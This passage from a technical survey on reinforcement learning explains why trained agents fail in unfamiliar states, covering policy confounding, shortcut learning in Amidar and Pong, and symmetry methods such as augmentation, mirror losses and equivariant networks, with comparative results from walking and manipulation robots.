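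Proposition 1 shows only that a smaller representation exists, not that a network will learn it. A policy that keeps the signal gets as much reward in training as one that drops it, so mathematically this is another case of solutions that tie in training but behave differently away from the agent's usual path. The additional claim is that training tends towards the solutions that exploit the agent's routine.

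### Keys, diversions and wider experience

Two more grid worlds test the idea. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key near one end of a corridor and carries it to a door at the other end. It can't observe whether it has the key, so it has to remember where it has been. During training it always starts near the key, and it always has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test it starts near the door without the key.

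An agent can solve Diversion without memory. Seven of the eight numbers in the observation give the agent's column, and the eighth gives its row. The best route stays in the top row, so a trained agent can ignore the eighth number until a diversion sign, added for the test, forces it into the bottom row. This case is harder to interpret than the maze because the trained agent no longer visits the bottom row at all, so a lack of recent data there could alone produce the same failure.

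PPO agents did badly in the test versions of all three tasks. Agents trained with DQN, which estimates Q-values and replays stored experience, did well in all of them, even long after settling on the best route. PPO learns only from episodes that its current policy has just produced, whereas DQN's stored experience still includes detours taken by earlier policies.

DQN lost this advantage when its memory held the last 10,000 steps instead of 100,000. To add variety, Suau and colleagues then had DQN with the small memory keep choosing a random action 10 percent of the time instead of phasing exploration out, and they replaced 20 percent of the PPO agent's actions with random ones.

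| Training | Frozen T-Maze | Key2Door | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | fails | fails | fails |
| DQN, 100,000 stored steps | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| DQN, 10,000 stored steps, 10% random actions | succeeds | little help | helps |
| PPO, 20% random actions | succeeds | little help | helps |

A later calculation in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) suggests why randomness did so little in Key2Door. In a similar corridor, an agent that moves completely at random has the key on 83 percent of its visits to the door end, and one that takes the best action 90 percent of the time has it on 99.9 percent. Replacing 20 percent of a perfect agent's actions with random ones produces the second agent, because there are only two possible moves and half of the random ones are correct. That agent would therefore reach the door end without the key only about once in a thousand visits.

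### How the learning rule can preserve information

*Breaking Habits* also tests a remedy that doesn't change the environment. Policy gradient methods make an action more or less likely according to a score. The score can be the action's Q-value or its advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average value of the state. With unlimited data, both scores give the same average update, but the choice matters when each update uses a small batch of samples.

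Suppose that the network has stopped distinguishing between some states. Suau shows that the advantage then equals

A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] · [Q(s, a) − Q̃],

where P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the probability of this state and action among all those that look the same to the network, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the others. The more common a combination is, the smaller its advantage, so routine successes stop dominating the updates.

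The table shows this for moving right, towards the door, when the network uses only the agent's location. The Q-value is 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the policy.

| Probability of the best action | Visits with the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

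If the score is the Q-value, every routine success counts in full toward strengthening the habit of moving right, and a rare failure without the key contributes nothing. Using the advantage instead makes one failure under the most practised policy in the table count for about as much as 166 successes.

In all three grid worlds, agents trained on advantages did well both in training and off the usual path, while agents trained on Q-values did badly off that path. This held for PPO and for REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method. PPO had failed in *Bad Habits* even though it used advantages. Suau attributes that failure to the way most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which makes the tiny scores of routine successes large again. In Key2Door, agents failed the test with rescaling and passed without it. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values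 in Key2Door and Diversion, but hardly at all in the Frozen T-Maze.

Repeating the signal swap gave a matching result. After 100,000 steps in the maze, the agents trained on Q-values ignored the signal everywhere except at the start, while those trained on advantages responded to it throughout. But the agents trained on advantages still used many different routes, whereas the others had settled on one route per signal. The agents trained on advantages may have kept responding to the signal because their updates gave more weight to rare cases, because their varied routes kept it useful, or both.

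Either way, changing how the algorithm scores actions can prevent the information loss, so it is not an inevitable result of optimal behaviour. Suau draws no conclusions about complex or high-dimensional tasks. All three environments are tiny, with discrete states and actions, and were designed to expose this problem.

### One filled segment in Amidar

An older experiment on a richer game shows that a small change can make a trained agent fail. In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player moves along a grid of lines, earns a reward the first time it covers each of 88 segments, and must avoid five enemies. Witty and colleagues built their own version of the game so they could alter it before play, and trained agents with an advanced form of DQN that received the last four screen images. Every training game began from the same position.

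They produced off-policy states in three ways. In the first, an agent took over a recorded human game after 100 to 900 steps, with recordings from four people who played 30 games each. In the second, it took over from a differently trained agent. In the third, it played normally, made 10 or 20 random moves, and then continued. To produce unreachable states, they changed the board, the enemies or the player's position before the game began.

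When one segment was already filled in, an agent earned roughly a tenth of its normal reward, even though it was, if anything, closer to finishing the level. Filling one to four segments and moving the player's starting position hurt performance the most. Agents often stood still and died without covering any segments.

To check that the altered games were playable, Witty and colleagues trained more agents on each kind of change. The table gives these agents' reward as a percentage of what the standard agent earned in the standard game.

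| Change before play | Reward of an agent trained with it |
|---|---|
| One segment added | 94% |
| Player starts in a random place | 90% |
| One to four segments filled | 77% |
| One enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

The two most damaging changes therefore left plenty of reward available. The low score in the last row is odd, because fewer enemies should make the game easier. But even training on that version produced a poor agent, so the score is weak evidence about generalisation.

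Witty and colleagues also compared the activity in the network's last layer in the altered games with its activity in training. The more it differed, the worse the agent did, and it differed most after the two most damaging changes. They mention that a network could also fail by treating meaningfully different states as the same. This happens in the Frozen T-Maze, where a network that ignores the signal can't distinguish an agent that slid onto the purple path from one that belongs there. The Amidar result looks more like a response to unfamiliar input.

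A different shortcut could still be involved. The game and the enemies' movements are deterministic, so under a settled policy the pattern of filled segments indicates how far the game has progressed, much as the clock does in the grid world. An agent that relied on this pattern could no longer tell how far the game had progressed if a segment was filled early. The experiments do not test this possibility.

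Attempts to improve generalisation had mixed results. Agents saved after 10 to 40 million training actions did slightly better in altered games than the fully trained agent, whose training reward levelled off at about 50 million. This is consistent with habits becoming fixed late in training, but the effect was minimal. Halving the fully connected layers or removing a convolutional layer also helped somewhat. Beginning each training game with 50 random actions helped most, nearly doubling the reward from states reached by people and from unreachable states.

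### How confident the errors are

If a network mistakes a new state for a familiar one, it should also predict a similar return. In Amidar, value estimates were too high in every kind of off-policy and unreachable state, while in the normal game the errors were small and evenly split between overestimates and underestimates. This is partly arithmetic, because when the agent earns almost nothing, any estimate that doesn't fall just as far becomes an overestimate. But the errors do show that the network failed to predict how far rewards would fall.

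*State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a driving simulator. They trained a value function on recorded driving with the CQL algorithm, then tested it at a roundabout with combinations of vehicles absent from the data. The function gave these states about the same values as familiar ones, even when the drive later failed. Duan and colleagues argue that exploration alone cannot solve this, because the training environment never contains the new combinations. The random starts in Amidar did help in states that training could not contain, but scores in most changed games stayed well below the reward available.

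Value estimates can also be inaccurate for unfamiliar actions. On simulated control tasks, *MAD-TD* (2024) reports much worse value estimates for actions that the current policy would choose but has not yet tried than for held-out recorded data. Making more updates per step of experience increased overestimation.

The relay test gives a less uniform picture. The table covers SAC agents that took over from other SAC agents and then fell. It compares their value estimates in those states with the estimates in their own usual states, and their return over the next 500 steps with that of the agent they replaced. (The estimates discount later rewards and the returns do not, so only the percentage drops are comparable.)

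| Robot | Value in own states | Value where the agent then fell | Drop in value | Drop in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 590 | 103 | 83% | 89% |
| Walker2d | 522 | 298 | 43% | 88% |
| Hopper | 363 | 337 | 7% | 45% |

The Humanoid's value estimates fell almost in line with its returns, so these were not confident errors. The Hopper's estimates barely changed, which fits Lan and colleagues' finding that choosing start states with low values made little difference on the Hopper.

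### Shortcuts that the game supplies

Agents also learn shortcuts unrelated to their own routines. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes one in the video game Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so trained agents use the paddle's height as a stand-in for the ball's. If the opponent stops moving while the ball approaches the agent, the agent's performance drops.

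This correlation comes from the opponent's programming and exists whatever the agent does, so it isn't policy confounding. Exploring the ordinary game would not remove it. The test also changes the game's rules, whereas an agent in the ordinary T-Maze could remove the link between signal and location by varying its route.

Such fragility was common across the study, in which Blüml and colleagues tested agents on altered versions of 15 Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms they tried, lost more than half its score on ten of the games. People who had practised only the original games scored higher on the altered versions of 13 of them, though part of that gain may have come from the extra practice.

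### Telling the two explanations apart

If training merely leaves behaviour undetermined in new states, errors there should have no consistent direction and should vary between training runs. A policy that has learned a shortcut should instead make a predictable error. It should take the action that would be right in a familiar state that shares the inputs it still uses, even when the two states differ in a single detail. An agent in the Frozen T-Maze that slides onto the purple path and walks to the purple goal fits this description, but an Amidar agent that stands still does not obviously fit it.

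A lack of data explains why an agent never learns to handle a state, whereas policy confounding can explain why an agent learns to handle it and then forgets, as the maze agents did. Policy confounding is therefore an appealing explanation for the relay agents' behaviour, but ordinary forgetting could produce the same behaviour without the agents learning any shortcut.

Other control results are just as ambiguous. PPO agents failed the relay test more often than SAC agents on all four robots, though only slightly more often on the Ant. This is the expected result if learning only from the current policy encourages shortcuts. But SAC also rewards varied actions, which could explain the difference, and TD3, which replays old experience as SAC does, still failed in most handovers between its own Humanoid agents. Diverse start states helped in every experiment that used enough of them. Both explanations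 predict this, because a wider range of states both supplies missing data and breaks accidental correlations.

Shortcuts could also explain failures in rotated states. On every familiar run, an Ant moves along the x axis, so its velocity along that axis equals its forward speed relative to its own body. A network could learn to balance the robot using either quantity. When the robot faces the other way, forward motion gives a negative velocity along x, and a policy that relied on that velocity would consistently respond as if the robot were sliding backwards. But no experiment described so far shows that turned robots fail for this reason.

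Researchers who train policies to imitate recorded behaviour have a similar disagreement. A driving policy may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and a policy that receives past observations may learn to repeat its last action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists both as cases of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on an input that predicts the right action but doesn't cause it. It also notes that some researchers attribute them to a shift in the states the policy encounters once its own actions affect what comes next.

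Repeating the signal swap on a walking robot would be more informative than another test of failure rates. Researchers could alter one input that the robot's gait has made redundant, such as a foot-contact reading, and measure how the robot's actions change at several points in training. If the policy first responds correctly to the input but later ignores it, and the robot then falls in states where that input matters, a learned shortcut would be the better explanation. If the policy never responded correctly in those states, lack of experience would be enough to explain the falls.

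## The view that symmetry has to be built into the learner

Wider experience is the natural remedy for policies that fail because they lack experience or have learned shortcuts. Researchers who work on symmetry argue that the learner's design is also a cause. An ordinary neural network receives a list of numbers, and nothing marks which ones describe a left leg and which a right leg. Its design therefore does not make it treat a state and its mirror image alike. On this view, a policy that must treat them alike needs a network or a training method designed for that purpose.

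### Lessons that do not transfer

Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, shows the problem with an agent that has to find a reward in a 7 by 7 grid with walls round the edge. Its very simple network receives the contents of all 49 squares and has separate weights for each square. If the agent learns not to move left while standing against the left-hand wall, the weights that change belong mainly to the square it is standing on. Two squares further down the same wall, other weights apply, so the agent has to learn again not to move left.

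Charniak then redrew the grid with the agent always at the centre, so that a wall on the agent's left appears in the same place wherever the agent stands. Another version also reused one set of weights for all four directions and their mirror images. The agents trained on up to 16 combinations of start and reward positions. The tests always put the reward somewhere new. Because the agent observes the reward's position, the test states were unreachable during training. The table gives the percentage of test games completed.

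| Training games | Ordinary grid | Agent at the centre | Agent at the centre, with rotation and mirror symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 35 | 89 |
| 4 | 26 | 88 | 97 |
| 16 | 28 | 90 | 100 |

A network this small has little chance of discovering such regularities by itself. But larger networks also learn lopsided behaviour, as Mittal and colleagues found when they trained robots with PPO. One task required ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to push a cube to a target. The cube and target appeared in every direction around the robot, yet the trained policies typically pushed with the same two legs and turned the robot round to use them. In another task, ANYmal learned to climb a box in only one direction. If it had to climb the other way, it turned round, climbed, and turned again on top.

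Even when balancing a pole on a cart, the policy behaved asymmetrically. It swung the pole up at once if the pole started flat on the right, but if the pole started flat on the left, the policy let it swing over to the other side first, which reduced its reward. Mittal and colleagues observe that such asymmetries tend to grow with further training.

### From smaller problems to symmetric networks

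The idea of exploiting symmetry is older than deep reinforcement learning. In 2001 Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto studied MDP homomorphisms, which map a Markov decision process (MDP) to a smaller one without losing anything that affects the reward. Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, describe such a map as a function f on states together with a function hₛ on the actions available in each state s. Marking the smaller process with a bar, the conditions are

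R̄(f(s), hₛ(a)) = R(s, a) and P̄(f(s') | f(s), hₛ(a)) = Σ P(s'' | s, a),

where the sum runs over every state s'' that f maps to the same place as s'.

For the pole on a cart, f can leave right-leaning states unchanged and reflect left-leaning ones, while hₛ reverses the force in the reflected states. The smaller process then has half as many states. Ravindran and Barto showed that an optimal policy for the smaller process yields an optimal policy for the original. If the pole leans left, the agent looks up the best force for the reflected state and reverses it. Their construction assumed finitely many states and actions, and Panangaden and colleagues extended it to continuous ones.

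Constructing the smaller process usually requires complete knowledge of the original and scales badly (Zhao, Howell and colleagues, 2024, *Equivariant Action Sampling for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) avoids this step by constraining the policy and value networks so that equivalent states receive equivalent outputs, and gives a numerical procedure for constructing suitable layers. These networks learned faster than unconstrained ones on the cart-pole task, a grid world and the video game Pong.

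### Converting every state to a standard view

An ordinary network can also become part of a symmetric policy. The designer picks one representative from each set of equivalent states, converts the current state into it, runs the network and converts the action back:

π(s) = g⁻¹ π̃(gs),

where π̃ is the ordinary network and g is the transformation that takes s to its representative. Heading normalisation does this for rotations, and Charniak's agent-centred grid is a similar device for shifts in position.

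The method needs a rule for choosing the representative, and the action can jump where the rule switches. For example, if the rule chooses right-leaning poles, a tiny movement through the vertical can reverse the force.

*On Learning Symmetric Locomotion* (Abdolhosseini, Ling and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that uses a clock to make a walking policy symmetric. A phase φ runs from 0 to 1 during each stride. The policy acts normally while φ is below 0.5, and its mirrored version, gπ(gs), takes over for the second half. The clock fixes how long each stride lasts, and the commands can change abruptly at the halfway point.

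### Training on transformed experience

Data augmentation changes the training data instead of the network. For each recorded step (s, a, r, s'), the algorithm adds a transformed copy (gs, ga, r, gs'), which is valid because the symmetry g leaves transitions and rewards unchanged. A robot that has stumbled to the left therefore also learns from a stumble to the right.

PPO makes this harder. It divides an action's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that collected the data, and it removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1. No policy collected the mirrored data. The obvious choice for the denominator is π_old(ga | gs), but an asymmetric policy may give that action an extremely small probability, which makes training unstable. Mittal and colleagues use the probability of the original action instead:

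ratio = π_new(ga | gs) / π_old(a | s).

If the old policy gave the original action a probability density of 0.4 and the mirrored action 0.004, the ratio starts at 0.01 instead of 1, so the mirrored step has very little influence on the update.

The correction still assumes that the policy is nearly symmetric at the start. Small initial weights help because they keep the average action close to zero in every state. When Mittal and colleagues started the cart-pole policy with large weights, augmentation led to lower returns and more asymmetry.

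### Penalising asymmetry

A mirror loss adds the squared equivariance error to the training objective. In the version that Yu, Turk and Liu proposed in 2018, the algorithm minimises

L_PPO + w Σₜ ‖π(sₜ) − gπ(gsₜ)‖²,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. They used w = 4.

The penalty disappears when the policy's actions in mirrored states match, whether or not those actions are good. A cart-pole policy that pushes with a force of 3 on one side and 1 on the other can remove the penalty by using 3, 1 or any other force on both sides. Mittal and colleagues consider this a disadvantage relative to augmentation, which uses the reward that followed to evaluate both original and mirrored actions. Abdolhosseini and colleagues also note that Yu's group found a clear benefit only when they combined the penalty with physical assistance that they gradually withdrew. Without that assistance, the penalty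 brought no significant improvement over PPO and made the humanoid perform worse.

### Networks that cannot break the symmetry

An equivariant network builds the symmetry into its weights. Consider a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and let M and N be the matrices that mirror its input and output. Mirroring the input must mirror the output, so WMx = NWx for every x. This means that

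WM = NW.

The simplest case has two inputs, the angles of the left and right knees, and two outputs, the torques for the left and right knees. The mirror swaps the members of each pair. Write W as [a b; c d], with a semicolon between the rows. Multiplying by M on the right swaps the columns and gives [b a; d c]. Multiplying by N on the left swaps the rows and gives [c d; a b]. These are equal only if a = d and b = c, so

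W = [a b; b a].

Two of the four free weights remain. One links each knee angle to the torque on the same side, and the other links it to the torque on the opposite side. Whatever the network learns from the left leg also changes how it controls the right leg.

A whole body also has joints along its centre line. The mirror leaves a forward bend of the waist unchanged but reverses a sideways lean. The same condition then gives the following pattern of weights:

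| Output | Forward bend | Sideways lean | Right limb | Left limb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward bend | a | 0 | b | b |
| Sideways lean | 0 | c | d | −d |
| Right limb | e | f | h | k |
| Left limb | e | −f | k | h |

Only eight of the 16 weights are free. Mirroring must also leave the constant terms unchanged, so they are equal for the two limbs and zero for the sideways lean. The activation function has to respect the symmetry too. A unit whose sign flips under mirroring needs an odd function such as tanh, because ReLU turns 2 into 2 but −2 into 0. If every layer meets these conditions, each one turns a mirrored input into a mirrored output, and so does the whole network.

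Abdolhosseini and colleagues tested a network of this kind on one task. Their main symmetric network is simpler and runs an ordinary network f twice. The left limbs receive f(s, gs) and the right limbs receive f(gs, s), so mirroring the state swaps the two outputs. They warn that normalising the inputs can break the symmetry. Many algorithms subtract each input's average over past experience, and a robot that has favoured one leg has different averages for its two knees. Calculating the averages from both the visited states and their mirror images avoids the problem.

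Hakoda, Liu and colleagues, in *Morphological Symmetry-aware Generalized Policy Network for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also use one network for both sides of the body. The network outputs actions only for the left side. To control the right side, the program gives the network the mirrored state and mirrors the action it outputs.

### Averaging a finished policy

Symmetry can even be added after training. For a finite group of |G| transformations, the averaged policy is

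π_G(s) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ π(gs),

where the sum runs over every g in the group. For a mirror this is half of π(s) + gπ(gs). Zhao and colleagues give the version for random policies, which averages the probabilities π(ga | gs).

They also prove that averaging cannot increase the policy's average error over a set of equivalent states. Let π∗ be an optimal policy that is itself equivariant, so that g⁻¹π∗(gs) = π∗(s). Then

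π_G(s) − π∗(s) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ [π(gs) − π∗(gs)].

The length of an average is never more than the average of the lengths (the triangle inequality), and mirrors and rotations don't change lengths. It follows that

‖π_G(s) − π∗(s)‖ ≤ (1/|G|) Σ ‖π(gs) − π∗(gs)‖.

The left-hand side is the averaged policy's error, which is the same in all the states equivalent to s. The right-hand side is the original policy's average error over those states.

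Zhao and colleagues' proof does not fully support their conclusion that an arbitrary policy is always worse than its averaged counterpart. Their inequality compares distance from one optimal policy, not return, and it allows averaging to increase the error in individual states. For example, the two-dimensional controller K = diag(−1, 0), trained from e₁ alone, makes no error at e₁ and an error of 1 at e₂. Averaging it over the four quarter-turns gives −½I, which makes half the correct push in every direction, so the error is ½ everywhere. Over 20 steps, averaging reduces the cost from 21 to 1.33 when starting at e₂ but raises it from 1 to 1.33 when starting at e₁.

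This is an excellent tradeoff here, because half a push still eventually brings the state to the origin. But a robot that needs at least three-quarters of the correct push to stay upright would now fall on both sides instead of only one.

### What the guarantees cover

Standard views, equivariant networks and averaging make a policy symmetric in every state, including states it has never visited, whereas augmentation and the mirror loss do not. Abdolhosseini and colleagues point out that training cannot enforce symmetry in regions the agent does not explore, and Hakoda and colleagues make a similar criticism of augmentation.

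The exact methods differ less from augmentation and the mirror loss than they seem to. If the robot has visited s but not its mirror image gs, augmentation and the mirror loss both train the policy at gs. If it has visited neither state, only the exact methods guarantee that it behaves equally well in both, though it may behave badly in both. The exact methods also keep the policy symmetric in states that it no longer visits, whereas a policy trained by augmentation can become asymmetric again there because PPO discards old data.

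Randomness in choosing actions can also break an exact symmetry. Some controllers generate random candidate actions and pick the one with the highest estimated value. A finite set of candidates is generally not symmetric, even if the value estimates are. Zhao and colleagues restore the symmetry by adding every transformed copy of each candidate to the set.

Exact symmetry causes trouble in neutral poses, which are their own mirror images. In these poses, a deterministic equivariant policy must give both legs the same action, so a character that starts with its feet together tends to hop. Abdolhosseini and colleagues usually solved this by adding random noise to the starting pose.

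Hakoda and colleagues use a different solution, which weakens their guarantee. They add a marker, (1, 0), to each observation. Mirroring changes the marker to (0, 1), so no observation is its own mirror image. Their proof of equivariance holds for observations that include the marker, but a robot physically in the mirrored pose still observes (1, 0) rather than (0, 1). The marker in effect identifies which side of the body the shared network is controlling, so the network can learn to control the two sides differently.

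### Four methods for walking

Abdolhosseini and colleagues compared augmentation, the mirror loss, the phase method and their two-pass symmetric network with ordinary PPO. They ran each method five times on four tasks. Walker2D and Walker3D are simulated walkers, Stepper requires the 3D character to cross randomly placed blocks, and Cassie is a two-legged robot that imitates a recorded motion. They measured how uneven each gait was by plotting each joint's position against its speed and comparing the left and right curves, so lower numbers mean a more even gait.

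| | Walker2D | Walker3D | Stepper | Cassie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1.06 | 2.16 | no steady gait | 0.49 |
| Augmentation | 0.39 | 1.61 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mirror loss | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Phase method | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Symmetric network | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Every method made the gait more even, but the only one with an exactly symmetric policy came first on just one task. It did worse than ordinary PPO on Walker3D by another measure, the difference between the average torques of the two legs, which was 10.6 percent compared with 6.4 percent for PPO. On Stepper, its difference was 29 percent. As with the limping humanoid, an equivariant policy can still produce an uneven gait.

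The researchers had expected symmetry to speed up learning, perhaps by a factor of two, but found no consistent effect. On Walker3D, ordinary PPO eventually got more reward than any of the symmetric methods. On Stepper, ordinary PPO failed to make progress across the blocks in all five runs. The phase method was clearly best on Cassie, where the motion to imitate was symmetric.

### Augmentation with the corrected ratio

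Mittal and colleagues judged augmentation more favourably. They measured success at the task instead of evenness of gait, a measure that suits tasks such as climbing, where the front and back legs are used differently. Besides the cart-pole and the two ANYmal tasks, they trained a three-fingered hand to turn a cube. The table compares ordinary PPO with augmented PPO. The gap is the largest difference in return between equivalent goals, such as climbing a box in front of the robot and climbing one behind it.

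| Task | PPO, average return | PPO, gap | Augmented, average return | Augmented, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | −2.507 | 0.353 | −1.928 | 0.003 |
| ANYmal climbing | 15.544 | 1.022 | 17.462 | 0.124 |
| ANYmal pushing | 16.331 | 2.255 | 18.373 | 0.424 |
| Turning a cube | 2,153 | 75.8 | 2,285 | 7.9 |

Because equivalent goals have equal optimal returns, every gap in the third column is a real loss of return. Augmentation removed at least four-fifths of each gap. The mirror loss also made policies more symmetric, but it slowed learning and lowered returns, and a larger penalty hindered learning more. Adding the mirror loss to augmentation did not necessarily help.

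Mittal and colleagues corrected the PPO ratio, chose tasks with several equivalent goals and used a different measure of success. Any or all of these choices could explain why their ranking differs from that of Abdolhosseini and colleagues, but no experiment has tested them separately.

### One policy for both halves of the body

Hakoda and colleagues ran the largest comparison, using ten symmetric tasks and five robots or pairs of robot hands. They compared ordinary PPO, augmentation with Mittal's correction, an equivariant network and two versions of their one-sided policy.

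The two versions differ in how they limit updates. If PPO limits the probability ratio for each half of the body to 1.2, the ratio for the whole action can reach 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The coupled version multiplies the two ratios first and applies the limit to their product, so both halves change together. The table gives the highest average reward during training, as a multiple of ordinary PPO's.

| Task | Augmentation | Equivariant network | One-sided, separate limits | One-sided, coupled limit |
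|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated humanoid, running | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| Simulated humanoid, backflip | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Small humanoid, walking | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Small humanoid, picking up a box | 1.07 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Upper-body humanoid, grasping a rod | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Two hands, opening doors | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Two hands, lifting a pot | 1.42 | 1.27 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
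| Two hands, swapping balls | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Four-legged robot, handstand | 0.96 | 0.26 | 1.03 | 1.15 |

The coupled version had the highest score on nine tasks. Ordinary PPO did poorly at swapping balls because it learned to throw only one of them. But symmetry alone did not guarantee good learning. Augmentation almost completely failed at grasping the rod, and the equivariant network mostly failed at the handstand. Hakoda and colleagues suspect that rigid constraints conflict with the lopsided data that random exploration produces, though they do not test this directly.

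Results on the real robots were similarly mixed. When the small humanoid had to pick up a box from a metre away, the coupled policy succeeded in seven of ten attempts and ordinary PPO in none. Both policies succeeded in every handstand attempt. These success rates don't measure how the policies would act in states missing from training.

### How much experience symmetry can save

Theory predicts a more regular benefit than these experiments found. Cioba and colleagues study regret, the total return that an agent loses during training compared with an optimal policy. For one standard algorithm that keeps a table of values, the upper bound on regret after T episodes grows as

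√(H³NT),

where H is the length of an episode and N is the number of state-action pairs. If the algorithm also learns from transformed copies of its experience, N becomes the number of sets of equivalent pairs. A large grid with all eight symmetries of a square has about an eighth as many sets as pairs. Dividing the bound by T gives the average loss per episode, √(H³N/T), so the agent reaches the same guaranteed level in about an eighth of the episodes.

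Cioba and colleagues prove their main result for a method that predicts the value of a new state-action pair from its similarity to earlier pairs. They build in the symmetry by averaging this similarity over all the transformations. The bound on regret then shrinks by a factor of |G|, the number of transformations, if the symmetry is exact and known in advance and the rewards and transitions are smooth enough.

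They tested the method on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes to avoid. The method had less regret than the same method without symmetry, both when each episode used a rotated or reflected copy of one layout and when the layouts were random. It also did better on 40 test layouts, although returns were still rising after 2,000 episodes. Across their experiments, the advantage early in training was not always as large as the theory predicts for long runs. In its basic form, the algorithm's running time grows with the fourth power of the number of episodes, so it is far from practical for a walking robot.

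A smaller upper bound does not prove that an algorithm learns faster, and the theorem does not cover PPO. Results with neural networks vary by task. Zhao and colleagues combined equivariant networks with planning and reached nearly optimal returns two to three times faster on several tasks, but the gain was slight for a single point moving in a plane.

### Copying competence

One objection is that symmetry only extends competence from one state to its equivalents, so it doesn't help when the policy can't handle any of them. Mirror symmetry can at most double the set of states that the training data covers. With it, a robot that has learned to recover from leaning left could also recover from leaning right, but it would not learn to get up from the floor. Mirror symmetry also wouldn't generally help a humanoid take over from a different policy, which may leave it in a posture that is neither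 familiar nor the mirror image of a familiar one.

Whether the controller trained from e₁ alone learns to act correctly at e₂ depends on which symmetry the designer builds in. If the controller is equivariant under rotation, K must have the form [p −q; q p]. Experience at e₁ then determines both numbers, p = −1 and q = 0, so training finds the ideal controller, −I. If the designer builds in only the reflection that reverses the second coordinate, K must have the form diag(p, q). This reflection does not map e₁ to e₂, so experience at e₁ leaves q undetermined, and the controller still does nothing at e₂.

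Some impressive demonstrations of generalisation consist entirely of such copying. Zhao and colleagues trained an ordinary network and a symmetric one to locate a marker in an image, using ten examples that all had the marker in the same quarter. The ordinary network did badly when the marker was in the other three quarters, and the symmetric one did much better. But rotating the training quarter covers the whole image, so every region in the test matched the training region in some orientation.

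Symmetry does more during training than the objection implies, however. If augmentation merely copied the best existing behaviour to equivalent goals, the average return could not rise by more than the original gap between the best and worst goals. In Mittal and colleagues' results, it rose by more than that on three of the four tasks, including climbing, where it rose by 1.9 points although the gap was only 1.0. On those tasks, the augmented policies must therefore have outperformed ordinary PPO even in its best direction, perhaps because they learned from more varied data or avoided a poor solution early on.

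The climbing task also shows a limit of augmentation. The robot always started facing the box early in training, and started at random angles later. Augmentation had supplied copies of its experience that were mirrored or turned by 180 degrees, but none at the angles in between. All the policies failed when the random angles began. The augmented policy recovered almost immediately, whereas ordinary PPO took much longer and the policies trained with a mirror loss did not always recover. Learning to climb both forwards and backwards had made the intermediate angles easier to learn, but the robot still had to practise them.

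## Whether wider experience teaches a policy the symmetry

Mittal and colleagues' robot learned to climb a box forwards and backwards, but still had to practise the angles in between. Researchers who favour more varied data would argue that a robot that has practised at every angle can manage without a symmetric network. But such a robot may have learned many separate answers to one problem. To find out whether it has learned the symmetry, we have to test it at angles it has not practised, preferably ones it could not have practised.

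### States that practice can and cannot reach

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, distinguish two kinds of generalisation. In reachable generalisation, test episodes begin in states that some policy could have reached during training. In unreachable generalisation, they begin in states that no policy could have reached, and the agent stays among such states throughout.

An agent can pass the reachable test by memorising good actions, so only the unreachable test rules out memorisation. Witty and colleagues noted that an agent can succeed in off-policy states the same way, and Weltevrede and colleagues concede that "generalisation" may be the wrong word for passing the reachable test like this.

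Most of the walking failures described so far happened in reachable states, since an Ant can turn round and a humanoid can adopt another agent's posture. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper on the same method, examines the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks. Only six of its environments can produce unreachable test episodes, because they contain a target that varies between episodes and that the robot cannot change. In the others, a robot could in principle get from any starting pose to any other, so enough practice could replace symmetry altogether.

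### How irrelevant states can help

A small example in *Explore-Go* shows why practice in reachable states might also help in unreachable ones. The agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross-shaped grid and has to move to the centre. It can also step from the end of one arm to the end of the next. Each of the four training games has a different starting arm and background colour. In the test, the background is white.

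Suppose the background is blue in the game that starts on the northern arm. An agent that takes the shortest route sees blue only while moving down that arm, so it can choose the best move from the colour alone. What it would do on the other three arms against blue doesn't affect its training score. But if it also practises there against blue, the best move is sometimes up, left or right, so the colour no longer predicts it. The agent has to use its position instead, which works just as well against a white background.

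This is an example of what Suau and colleagues call policy confounding, because the link between colour and move exists only while the agent takes its usual route. It is also a simple case of learning a symmetry, since recolouring the grid leaves the transitions, rewards and best action unchanged. The extra states are in effect recoloured copies of familiar ones, so Weltevrede and colleagues describe exploration as an implicit form of data augmentation. Unlike ordinary augmentation, exploration does not require anyone to know the transformation in advance.

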